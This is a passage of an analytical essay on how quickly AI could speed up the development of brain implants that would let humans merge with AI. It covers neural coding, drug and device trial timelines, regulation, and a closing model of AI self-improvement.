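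Finding the target *r\** is the bigger problem. For vision, a model can estimate how the cortex would respond to an image of a chair, and a program can then try to reproduce that response. Doing the same for the idea that a friend's argument has a flaw would first require knowing what pattern of activity stands for that idea in the user's brain.

### From wiring to meaning

A perfect connectome wouldn't supply that pattern, partly because electron microscopy requires a dead brain cut into slices, so the map always comes from a brain other than the user's. Brains have the same large regions in roughly the same places, but the connections that store what someone has learned differ from person to person.

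A wiring map also leaves out much of what determines how neurons behave. The size of a synapse only roughly indicates its strength. Sleep, attention and chemicals such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond from one minute to the next. The same pulse could therefore have different effects in the morning and the evening, even if no connection had changed.

A wiring map alone can still reveal a lot about how a brain works. In 2024, researchers led by Philip Shiu turned the fly connectome into a simulation in which all neurons followed the same basic rules. When they activated the virtual neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. This is good evidence that maps can explain short, built-in pathways from a sensation to a movement. Human ideas depend far more on learning, and nobody knows whether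 the same method would work for them.

Scientists know a little about how brains represent concepts. In 2005, researchers recording from epilepsy patients found a neuron that responded to different photographs of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. So some neurons represent something quite abstract. But the researchers had to search for that neuron, and the corresponding neurons would be different in another patient. Making it fire might bring Halle Berry to mind, but it wouldn't convey anything about her. The meaning of a sentence also depends on how its concepts relate to each other, and no one has found a general code for those relations.

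Another approach is to copy a pattern of brain activity without understanding it. Smithsonian Magazine describes a technique called cortical mirroring, in which researchers recorded a paralysed man's brain activity while he imagined being touched and then recreated it with stimulation. He regained some feeling and movement, though he also received stimulation of his spinal cord and skin. In 2018, another team recorded patterns in epilepsy patients' hippocampi, which help to form memories, and used a model of those patterns to guide stimulation. The patients' short-term memory improved by about 35%.

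These two methods are probably the closest anyone has come to writing something like a thought into the brain. But both start with activity that the person's brain has already produced. They could strengthen a memory or bring back a feeling, but an AI sending someone new information would have no earlier recording to copy.

Transformative AI would speed up the search for a code. It could analyse far more recordings than people can and propose experiments to distinguish between theories. Those experiments need electrodes in the memory and planning regions of living people's brains, so the same shortage of data that limits decoding also limits this work.

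### Letting the brain learn the code

Engineers may not have to work out how the brain encodes information if the brain can learn to interpret a device's signals. The best evidence comes from cochlear implants, which more than a million people have received. The implants replace the input to roughly 30,000 nerve fibres with at most a couple of dozen electrodes. Speech sounds strange and mechanical to many people at first, but with practice many can hold a conversation without lip-reading.

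Sensory substitution goes further by sending information through a sense that doesn't normally carry it. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a camera to 400 vibrating points on the back of a chair. Blind volunteers learned to recognise objects, and even faces, from the vibrations. When they moved the camera themselves, they began to feel that the objects were in front of them rather than on their backs.

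Some evidence suggests that this also works with electrodes in the cortex. *Historical perspectives, challenges, and future directions of implantable brain-computer interfaces* cites a study in which monkeys reached more accurately when given artificial signals about arm position. The researchers chose a consistent code without trying to imitate the natural one, and the monkeys learned what it meant.

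But learning to interpret a signal doesn't necessarily change how it feels. *Chronic Use of a Sensitized Bionic Hand Does Not Remap the Sense* studied amputees whose artificial hands stimulated nerves in the arm. When a sensor on the thumb produced a feeling somewhere else on the hand, the feeling stayed there even after long use. Sensations from the touch implants in the cortex were just as stable. This stability is convenient for engineers, but it suggests that adult brains don't simply rewire themselves to suit a device.

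Interpreting an artificial signal can also be tiring. People with an earlier retinal implant, Argus II, built up a personal "lexicon of flashes" through long training, according to *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology*. Yet in one long-term study, all ten users had stopped using the device after an average of just over three years, partly because using it took so much concentration. Cochlear implants probably do better because they feed a rough version of the normal signal into the normal pathway, so the brain has less to learn.

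AI could help by designing a code for each user. The four settings in the touch experiment had ten levels each, which makes 10,000 combinations, and testing all of them at five seconds each would take about 14 hours. With 64 electrodes, each either on or off, there are about 18 billion billion patterns, far too many to test. A program could choose the most informative patterns to test and predict the rest, and it could keep adjusting the code as the user improved. But it couldn't run the tests faster than the person can feel the patterns and respond.

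A learned code would have to be fast to be worth having. If speech at 150 words a minute carries 40 bits per second, reading at 250 words a minute carries about 67. An implant with 64 patterns that the user could reliably tell apart would convey six bits per pattern, so to match reading, it would have to deliver about 11 patterns a second and the user would have to understand them at that speed. One of the first people with a visual cortex implant read at most 8.5 characters a minute, according to *Clinical Progress and Optimization of Information Processing in Artificial Visual Prostheses*.

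Someone who mastered such a code would have a new sense through which an AI could send them messages, and they could answer if the implant could also read out their replies. But they would still have to notice each message and work out what it meant, much as a reader of Braille does, so the AI would communicate with them without becoming part of how they think.

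## How far AI has shortened drug and device development so far

Too few brain implants have gone from idea to market for anyone to measure how much AI speeds up the process. Drugs provide a better test, because AI companies have worked on them for more than ten years and have taken dozens of molecules into human trials. These companies now often reach the first human trial years sooner than usual, but there is no sign yet that AI has shortened the trials themselves.

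### The usual route to approval

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, and improve it until they have a candidate worth testing in people. Preclinical tests in cells and animals come next. Phase 1 trials mainly check safety, often in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 trials test it in larger groups. A regulator then reviews the results.

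Makers of high-risk implants follow a similar route, but they have no standard timetable.

| Stage | New drug | High-risk implant |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery or design | 2.5 to 4 years to a candidate | Prototypes and bench tests |
| Preclinical tests | 3 to 6 years from target to phase 1, including discovery | Animal tests that last months or years |
| Human trials | A median of 8.3 years for the whole clinical stage | A feasibility study in a few people, then a pivotal trial |
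| Regulator's review | Usually 6 to 12 months | 180 days under FDA rules, often longer in practice |

The figure for human trials comes from *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review that also reports that about 7.9% of drugs entering phase 1 win approval. Cancer drugs take even longer, with an average of 10.8 years for the three trial phases according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

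### Faster from target to candidate

The best-documented AI drug is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, which treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable disease that scars the lungs. Insilico's software searched biological data and published research for proteins involved in both fibrosis and ageing, and ranked one called TNIK first. A second program then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK's structure.

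Getting from the target to a preclinical candidate took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. In *AI Meets IPF*, the company says it takes an average of 13 months to get from the start of a project to a candidate, and about 30 months to reach human testing. The usual time from target to phase 1 is 3 to 6 years, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field's failures.

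If a typical project takes 4.5 years to reach phase 1 and 8.3 years after that, cutting the first part to 2.5 years reduces the total from 12.8 years to 10.8, or by about 16%. The project would still take 8.3 years even if discovery were instant.

The savings also look smaller if the timeline includes earlier work. AI drug companies took a median of 6.5 years from their founding to their first phase 1 trial, according to a 2026 conference analysis cited in *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Much of that time presumably went into building software and raising money, which a company's later projects don't have to repeat. But the timeline for a single project can leave out a lot of work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* mentions that an earlier AI project was criticized because its widely quoted timeline didn't include the time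 spent developing the model.

More money hasn't always brought faster results either. Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind's parent company set up to design drugs with AI, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. By mid-2026 it hadn't tested a drug in a person, although its head had expected trials by the end of 2025.

### Success rates in trials

AI could also save time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. *Redefining drug discovery* reports a 2024 analysis of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023. Of these, 21 (87.5%) succeeded, compared with 40 to 65% of drugs in the past. With only 24 molecules, the true rate could be as low as about 68%, still slightly above the historical range. In phase 2, which fewer molecules had completed, about 40% succeeded, much the same as for other drugs.

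AI may not deserve the credit for the phase 1 result. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI projects work on familiar targets with familiar chemistry, so safety problems are less likely from the start. Companies also use the label "AI-discovered" loosely.

The British company BenevolentAI tested an eczema treatment on 91 adults and found that it was safe but didn't reduce itching or inflammation as hoped. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Choosing a target that matters to the disease is harder, because nobody fully understands the biology involved.

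The chance of getting through all three phases is the product of the chances of passing each one:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3$$

Suppose the phase 2 rate is 40% and the phase 3 rate is 57.8%, the average that Ruxandra Teslo gives in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). Raising the phase 1 rate from 52.5%, the middle of the historical range, to 87.5% then raises *P* from about 12% to 20%. A company would then need about five candidates per success instead of eight. That would save a lot of money but less time, because a company can test several candidates at once and each still has to go through every phase.

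In the 2026 conference analysis, 117 AI-enabled treatments had entered human trials. Sixty had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. There is therefore little evidence from the later stages, and these counts can't be read as success rates because many of the trials are still running.

### Rentosertib's trials

Insilico's phase 2a trial, published in 2025, enrolled 71 patients in China and treated them for 12 weeks. Doctors measured how much air each patient could force out after a deep breath, which normally declines as the disease progresses. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 millilitres.

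This result is promising, but the trial was very small. The two groups differed by about 119 millilitres, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a 95% range from about −10 to 250. Because that range includes zero, the drug may have no effect on lung capacity.

The phase 3 trial, which should settle the question, will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks at 47 centres in China. Its main measure is how fast lung capacity declines over a year, according to Respiratory Therapy. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose, and called the study the first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. IntuitionLabs lists an AI-engineered asthma antibody from another company that started phase 3 nine months earlier.

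The last patient in the phase 2a trial finished in August 2024, and phase 3 treatment began about 25 months later, a longer gap than the 18 months it took to get from target to candidate. The phase 2a trial enrolled its patients at 22 sites in nine months. At the same rate per site, the phase 3 trial will need about 19 months to enrol everyone, and the last patient will finish a year of treatment around April 2029. Better recruitment could bring that date forward, but a better drug-design program can't shorten the year of treatment.

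### Approvals and borderline cases

As of mid-October 2026, the FDA had approved no drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027.

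It is debatable whether the pill zasocitinib was designed by AI, as some news outlets say. Its designers started around 2016 and relied on physics-based simulations of how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. They also chose a protein that another company was already targeting with a drug that was approved in 2022. Whether or not zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, it took about ten years to get from the start of the project to FDA review.

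The FDA (2026) approved lirafugratinib, a treatment for bile duct cancer, in September. It came from Relay Therapeutics, which uses simulations of moving proteins to design drugs. Someone who counts any heavy use of computation as AI could call it the first approved AI drug, but its approval is little evidence of what today's AI can do.

The largest time saving in the approval stage came from a change in policy. The FDA approved daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug, only 40 days after its maker applied, under a programme that prioritises selected drugs, according to BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026). Regulators can evidently move much faster when they want to, but this shortened only the review, after the trials had finished.

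### Devices with AI inside, and devices that AI helped develop

The FDA's list of medical devices that contain AI has more than a thousand entries. Many are programs that examine medical scans, for example to alert a doctor to a possible stroke. The list shows that regulators will approve AI products, but not that AI made any of them quicker to develop. Scan-reading programs also don't have to survive for years in living tissue, as an implanted brain interface does.

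There is little evidence that AI has sped up the development of brain implants. No manufacturer seems to have published a comparison of its development times with and without AI. The clearest gains come after surgery, when a company can improve the decoder without changing the hardware, as Neuralink did for Noland Arbaugh and later with its pretrained models.

Neuralink's own history shows how long the earlier stages can take:

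- **2016:** Elon Musk and a group of engineers and scientists start the company.
- **2019 to 2021:** Neuralink presents its threads and robot, then shows implants working in pigs and in a monkey that plays Pong with its mind.
- **2022:** The FDA turns down a request to start human trials. Its concerns include the battery, threads that might move through the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the implant safely.
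- **May 2023:** The FDA gives permission for a first trial.
- **January 2024:** Arbaugh receives the first implant.

Neuralink took about seven and a half years to go from founding to first patient, a year longer than the median for AI drug companies. Ten years after it started, it still has no product on the market. Despite its money and engineering talent, it still had to do the physical tests. The FDA had good reason to worry about the threads, though Arbaugh's pulled out of the brain instead of travelling through it.

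Better AI might have helped Neuralink find such problems sooner by simulating how the brain shifts inside the skull. But the company expected much less movement than it found in Arbaugh, so a simulation based on that expectation would have been wrong too.

### Could trials take one year?

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei whether clinical trials would still hold back medicine once AI became very capable. Patel said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei suggested that as AI designs better drugs, trials will become much faster and might take one year.

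Teslo, a genomics researcher who co-founded a project to make clinical trials easier to run, replied that this confuses a trial's chance of success, which better drugs would improve, with how long the trial takes. Even if everyone is confident in a drug, its developers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators, ship supplies and wait for the body to respond.

Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Tests in rats predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work, and 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Because fractures are rare, a typical phase 3 trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

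Amodei is on firmer ground with his 2024 argument that very effective drugs need smaller trials. A standard formula shows how much smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two treatments, each group needs about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people, where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of patients who respond to each treatment. In the trial that Stein Gold (2026) discusses in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on an approved rival. Detecting a difference that large takes about 54 people per group. If zasocitinib had been only five percentage points better, it would have taken about 860.

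The same reasoning weakens Teslo's osteoporosis example. Suppose 3% of untreated people break a bone within three years. A three-year trial needs about 9,600 people if the drug prevents 30% of those fractures, but only 700 if it prevents 90%. With about 2,100 people, the trial of the more effective drug could finish in one year. The rat tests have made it easier to predict whether a drug will work at all, which is different from finding one that works extremely well.

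However, new drugs often have to beat existing treatments, which leaves less room for a large effect. Small trials are also bad at finding rare side effects. If none of 54 people has a particular complication, it could still affect about one person in 20. And however large a treatment's effect, a one-year trial can't detect harm that takes five years to appear.

The COVID vaccines, Amodei's favourite example, also show how circumstances can speed up a large trial. Their trials enrolled tens of thousands of people, but governments spent heavily, volunteers were easy to find, and infections were so common that results came quickly.

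Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when a drug works overwhelmingly well, but doesn't think this will solve the problem for most diseases. She points to two other obstacles:

- AI needs data from people to design better drugs, and small early trials are the main source. Slow trials therefore also slow down the AI. She suggests copying Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. People in the industry told her this is about twice as fast as in the United States.
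- For slow diseases, researchers need early measurements that reliably predict the final outcome, such as bone density for fractures. AI can help find them, but getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, largely because companies held the data separately and the approval process was unclear.

Amodei doesn't seem to have answered her in detail, but his forecast of 5 to 10 years for most diseases allows for trials longer than a year. On the evidence so far, one year looks much too short as an average, but possible for a drug with a large, quick benefit if regulators cooperate and recruitment is fast.

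### From drugs to brain implants

Some lessons from drugs should apply to implants. AI can help engineers reach a promising design sooner, but it is less able to predict what will happen in a human body, and data from the first patients is especially valuable.

A company can update an implant's decoder every week and improve the hardware between patients, whereas a drug molecule stays the same throughout its trials. AI can therefore learn from an implant trial while it is still running. An implant's benefit is also quick to measure, and a trial needs only a few participants to detect a large one.

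Implants do worse than drugs on safety. Patients in the rentosertib trial could stop taking the pills, and their side effects went away. Removing an implant takes another operation. Checking its long-term safety also still takes years, though regulators may let patients with few other options have a device before all the results are in.

Healthy people who want to merge with AI would have a weaker case for that kind of exception, because they need the device less and have more to lose if it fails.

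## The waiting times AI cannot remove, and what they add up to

Even a perfectly designed implant would take years to reach healthy people. Some of the wait is biological, because tissue takes time to heal and scar. The rest comes from rules and customs, and from shortages of money, hospitals and patients. A government can change a rule and an investor can pay for more hospitals, but neither can fit five years of wear on an implant into one year.

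### Delays set by biology

The brain needs time to settle after surgery. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* reports that impedance stabilised within six months in one person with electrodes on the surface of the brain. Signals from the first few months may therefore be a poor guide to later performance.

Some failures take much longer to appear. The same review describes a woman who used an implant from a research programme in Utrecht at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, she had no other way to start a conversation. Her implant would have been judged a success in a three-year trial. But she used it less after about the sixth year, and after 7.5 years it had become too unreliable to use, though nobody found a technical fault.

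More participants can't replace this kind of follow-up. The 14 people in the BrainGate trials had their implants for an average of 872 days, or about 12,200 days in total. A company could collect as many days by giving 12,200 people implants and watching each for one day, but it would learn only about bleeding and other immediate harm. Adding people helps a trial find rare side effects, but it doesn't make late side effects appear sooner.

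Users also need time to learn. Dong Hui, who was paralysed from the neck down, trained with China's NEO implant for 11 months before he wrote his name, according to MIT Technology Review's *China has approved the world’s first invasive brain-computer chip* (2026). One of Neuralink's participants moved a cursor within an hour of surgery, so learning time depends heavily on the task. An AI tutor could make practice more efficient, but an artificial sense would probably still take months to master.

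Finding early markers of failure would be the best way to shorten these waits. Impedance is one candidate, because an implant can measure it without another operation. Researchers examined 980 electrodes that surgeons had removed from three people after 2.6 to 5.8 years. For one type of coating, impedance tracked several kinds of damage, but the relationship didn't hold across all materials and arrays.

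AI might find a combination of measurements that works better. Lab-grown tissue and simulations could also rule out bad designs, and Amodei hopes they will reduce the number of rounds of human trials. But few long-term results exist to check such methods against. One count of long-term trials between 1998 and 2023 found only 67 people with implants.

### Delays set by rules and custom

An American company needs permission from the FDA and the hospital's ethics board before testing a new brain implant in people. In 2011, the median time to get full FDA permission for a device trial was more than 400 days, according to *Regulation of Neurological Devices and Neurointerventional Endovascular Approaches for Acute Ischemic Stroke*. Congress and the FDA later reformed the process. The FDA and ethics board reviews also overlap, which Teslo considers a waste of time for most early drug trials.

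The first human trial comes next. Neuralink implanted its first participant in January 2024 and announced 34 months later, in November 2026, that it had permission for a pivotal trial (Silverman).

*Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) covers the remaining steps for 27 high-risk devices that the FDA approved under a programme for unmet medical needs. The median pivotal trial took three years and the median review took 15 months. The median time from the start of the trial to approval was four years and eight months. An implanted hearing device needed about two years and 60 patients, while a metal hip system took more than nine years.

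Reviews have since become faster. Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues (2024), in *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, found a median review time of just under a year for devices approved from 2013 to 2023, and about eight months for those with special status. AI could shorten reviews further, because some of that time is spent waiting for companies to answer the FDA's questions. Companies can also apply before a trial ends, as they did for 12 of the 25 devices for which Rising and Moscovitch had the dates.

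Long follow-up delays a product only if it is on the critical path, the chain of steps that must follow one another and so sets the shortest possible project time. Neuralink's first trial should run until January 2031, according to CenterWatch's *Precise Robotically IMplanted Brain-Computer InterfacE*, and Neuralink's *PRIME Study Brochure* (2023) asks participants for five years of follow-up with 20 visits. Yet the FDA let the company move on to a pivotal trial more than four years before that date. Follow-up would hold up the next step only if regulators insisted on seeing the results first, which they might well do for healthy people.

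Some regulators already move faster. NEO's developer began implanting it in October 2023, according to Puresource News, and China approved it 29 months later, after a trial with 32 cases (Fudan University, *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026)). A hospital in Shanghai did the first commercial implant four months after that (Liu, *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026)). But NEO sits on top of the dura and doesn't enter the brain, so its safety was easier to establish. A device from another Chinese company, NeuroXess, has electrodes that go under the dura, and it entered a fast-track review in July 2026 (Qi, *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (2026)).

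The United States has a shortcut for devices that treat rare conditions. If a condition affects no more than 8,000 Americans a year, a company can show safety and probable benefit in a much smaller trial (Loeb and Richmond, 2021, *Turning Neural Prosthetics Into Viable Products*). That could help someone with a rare form of paralysis, but a device meant only for merging with AI wouldn't qualify because it doesn't treat a rare disease.

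Shorter testing would also leave more faults for users to discover. Even after the normal FDA approval process, companies recalled 29% of the devices in Kadakia and colleagues' study, and about 9% of the devices had a recall in the most serious class.

### Delays set by resources

The median trial in Rising and Moscovitch's study took three years, but its main measurement needed only 12 months of follow-up. The other two years or so presumably went mostly on recruiting patients and analysing the data. The median trial had 297 patients. Ten hospitals that each enrol one patient a month would need about 30 months to recruit that many, while 50 would need six. AI can help find suitable patients, but each new hospital also needs trained surgeons and, for Neuralink's implant, a robot.

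Financial problems can delay a device for longer than biological ones. Loeb and Richmond describe the history of the Clarion cochlear implant. Researchers tested its forerunner in patients from about 1974 to 1983. The first attempt to transfer it to a manufacturer failed, and engineers had to redesign it for production around 1990. The FDA approved it in 1995, but it became profitable only in about 1999, after a long struggle to get insurers to pay for it. Better funding could have saved several of those 25 years without any scientific advance.

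AI could attract that funding by making trials shorter. Teslo cites a study of cancer drugs which estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner increases research investment by 7 to 23%. Funding is also growing in China. Liu reports that the country's brain interface companies raised more in the first four months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that a new state venture fund covering the sector will run for 20 years.

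Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* predicts that the number of experiments laboratories can run will be the main limit on automated science. More money and robots would raise that limit, but they wouldn't shorten an experiment that has to last a year.

### What the COVID-19 vaccines compressed

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known example of fast medical development, and Moderna's shows where the time went:

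| Date | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists in China publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and American government scientists settle on a design | 2 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July | The large trial begins | 198 |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises emergency use | 342 |

Designing the vaccine took two days, so an AI that did it instantly would have saved two days out of 342. The two-day design depended on years of earlier work on related viruses and on mRNA, which AI might have shortened a great deal.

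Most of the time saved came from overlapping the steps. Companies started new trial phases before the previous ones had finished, and factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments paid for much of this, so companies risked less of their own money. Regulators also reviewed data as it arrived.

The human immune system didn't speed up. Moderna's two doses had to be four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half the volunteers to have two months of safety follow-up after the second dose. Those waits took up about three months of a large trial that lasted less than five. Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the vaccines in about two months. After the gap between doses, that would have left only about a month to see whether vaccinated people caught the virus less often and watch for side effects. Many people were dying every day, so taking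 that risk might have been right.

Doctors recognised in 2021, when the vaccines were already in wide use, that they occasionally caused heart inflammation, mostly in young men. The trials had been too small to show this. An implant would be a harder case because it stays in the brain for years, whereas a vaccine's ingredients break down fairly quickly. Governments would also have to see merging as an emergency before they spent as much money or accepted as much uncertainty as they did for the vaccines.

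### Adding up the steps

If the steps of a project have to follow one another, its total length is

$$T = \sum_i \frac{L_i}{s_i}$$

where *L<sub>i</sub>* is how long step *i* takes without AI and *s<sub>i</sub>* is how many times faster it becomes. This is a more detailed version of the earlier formula, which divided all work into thinking and waiting. The table applies it to an imaginary new implant.

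| Step | Years without AI | Speed-up | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Animal tests | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| First human trial | 2 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Large trial | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Review | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **12** | | **5.9** |

The whole project becomes only twice as fast, even though the design step becomes ten times as fast. Making design instant would save another 0.3 years, while making the large trial 2 times as fast instead of 1.5 times as fast would save 0.5 years. An AI company that wanted better brain interfaces soon might therefore do more good by paying for trial sites than by training an AI that is better at design.

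The lengths and speed-ups are guesses, but the data make some of them plausible. A three-year trial that includes a one-year measurement would take two years if recruitment and everything else took half as long, a speed-up of 1.5. A one-year review is close to the recent median. Two years for the first human trial is optimistic, since Neuralink took nearly three to go from its first implant to permission for the next stage.

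### When each device depends on the last

Merging in the full sense would probably take more than one new implant. Researchers might first need an implant that records from the memory regions of healthy brains, then one that writes to those regions, and then one that does both across much of the brain. If each design depends on people's experience with the previous implant, the waiting times add up.

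A new generation doesn't have to wait until the previous device is on sale. It can start after the first human trial, and only the final device has to go through the large trial and the review. With *G* generations and the AI speed-ups above, the total is

$$T = G\,(0.3+1.5+1.6) + 2.0 + 0.5 = 3.4\,G + 2.5$$

| Generations | Years without AI | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 9.3 |
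| 3 | 28 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 44 | 19.5 |

Companies can avoid some of these cycles by making small changes between patients, as Neuralink did when it altered its surgery after the first participant's threads came loose. A software update doesn't require a new generation either, but a new material or electrodes in a new part of the brain probably do.

### Running many designs at once

AI could also develop many devices in parallel, which is a large part of why Amodei expects so much progress in so few years. Parallel development helps most when designs often fail. *Regulatory approval of new medical devices* followed 218 devices that had appeared in clinical studies and found that 45% eventually reached the American market, mostly through a route for lower-risk products. Cochlear implants may be a better guide. About 13% of academic cochlear implant projects succeeded. Three led to the main implants,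 while about 20 others never led to a successful product.

At that rate, a company that tried one design at a time would need between seven and eight attempts on average. If each attempt took 3.4 years, it would take about 26 years to find a design worth putting into a large trial. If the company tried ten independent designs at once, it would have a 75% chance of finding one within 3.4 years.

However, ten designs with ten participants each would require brain surgery on 100 people, about three times as many as Neuralink has implanted so far. Most would receive a device that turned out not to be good enough. Ethics committees might accept this for patients who could benefit even from a mediocre implant, but it would be harder to justify for healthy volunteers.

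Parallel work also can't replace successive generations of devices. If the design of the third device depends on results from the second, testing a hundred versions of the second makes a good result more likely, but researchers still have to wait for the trial to end.

### From two years to more than ten

The table compares the example with a faster and a slower case. Times run from the arrival of transformative AI, set at the start of 2029 for illustration.

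| Years for each step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Animal tests | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| First human trial | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Large trial | 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Review | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Total for one generation** | **2.0 (2031)** | **5.9 (late 2034)** | **11.0 (2040)** |
| **Total for three generations** | **4.0 (2033)** | **12.7 (2041)** | **21.0 (2050)** |

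The fast case needs four things to go right:

- Six months of animal tests have to show reliably whether an electrode will last.
- Regulators have to accept less than a year of data from each trial and collect the rest after approval. The FDA has proposed something similar for devices that meet serious unmet needs.
- Hospitals and factories have to be ready before the results are in.
- The device has to work without a major redesign.

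If each of these had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 6%. In the slow case, AI improves design but not much else, and regulators want longer follow-up because the users are healthy.

The dates for one generation are a little pessimistic for companies that have already started. If Neuralink's pivotal trial begins in early 2027 and takes the median time to approval, its current implant could go on sale in late 2031 without help from transformative AI. But that implant lets people with paralysis move a cursor, and merging in the full sense would need several more generations.

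The main disagreement is whether the speed-ups would stay the same or, as Amodei expects, grow as AI found ways around more of the obstacles. If the first generation takes 3.4 years and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, three generations and final approval take about 9.9 years instead of 12.7. If that trend never stopped, any number of generations would fit into 14 years.

Teslo points out that better designs don't shorten recruitment or follow-up, which is a reason to doubt that the trend would continue. Researchers may also need to test each new electrode for at least a year to find out whether it keeps working. Each generation would then add at least a year, even if superintelligence did all the design.

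Both arguments seem partly right. AI could probably remove much of the paperwork and avoid many failed designs, and it might find early markers that save years of animal tests. But nobody has yet validated such a marker for brain implants, so it would be unwise to count on one for the first few generations. On present evidence, a reasonable guess is that a clearly better version of today's implants would arrive about six years after transformative AI, and merging in the full sense more than ten years after it.

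Most people would have to wait longer than these dates suggest, because approval is only the start of wider use. Deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease and tremor with implanted electrodes, received its first FDA approval in 1997. It works well, but only 1 to 2% of eligible Americans with Parkinson's or essential tremor have the operation each year, according to *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

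## Whether AI improves itself faster than it can improve augmented humans

An implant that takes six years to develop would connect its users to whatever AI exists six years later. AI that can do research on brain interfaces can also do research on AI, where results come much sooner. People with interfaces could therefore improve quickly by medical standards and still fall further behind AI.

### Two loops that run at different speeds

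In both kinds of research, an AI proposes a change, someone or something tests it, and the result guides the next proposal. The table compares the two loops.

| | Improving AI | Improving a brain interface |
|---|---|---|
| One experiment | Minutes to days on computer chips | Months to years in animals and people |
| What it needs | Chips, electricity and data | Laboratories, surgeons and volunteers as well |
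| Spreading an improvement | Copying the software | An operation on each user, unless the improvement is in the decoder |
| Who does the next round | The improved AI | AI and engineers, whom a better implant helps only if it makes its users better researchers |

A whole project in the AI research benchmark described below may take up to 120 hours. One generation of implants takes about 3.4 years in the middle estimate for AI-assisted development. In that time, an AI could finish almost 250 such projects one after another, and many more if it ran them in parallel.

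AI self-improvement also has slow steps. Training a new leading model can take months, and chip factories take years to build. But AI research has so far gained nothing from better brain interfaces, even though better AI speeds up work on them.

*The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarises an argument by JS Denain and Anson Ho. They think predictions about automated research often rely entirely on AI becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard the technology is to build. Brain interfaces are a good example, since most of their development time goes on testing.

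### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fizzles

The best-known model of AI improving itself is in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. The model assumes that AI can do all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed, so progress has to come from software, including training methods, data and model design.

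Two forces pull in opposite directions. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. The balance depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *t<sub>k</sub>* is the time that doubling number *k* takes, then

$$\frac{t_{k+1}}{t_k} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

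This follows because each doubling needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much work as the one before, and there is twice as much research capacity to do it.

Forethought illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers, which take two months, double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two AIs take three months, and if the one after that needs 18, the four AIs take four and a half months, so progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the total time stays under eight months, however many doublings there are.

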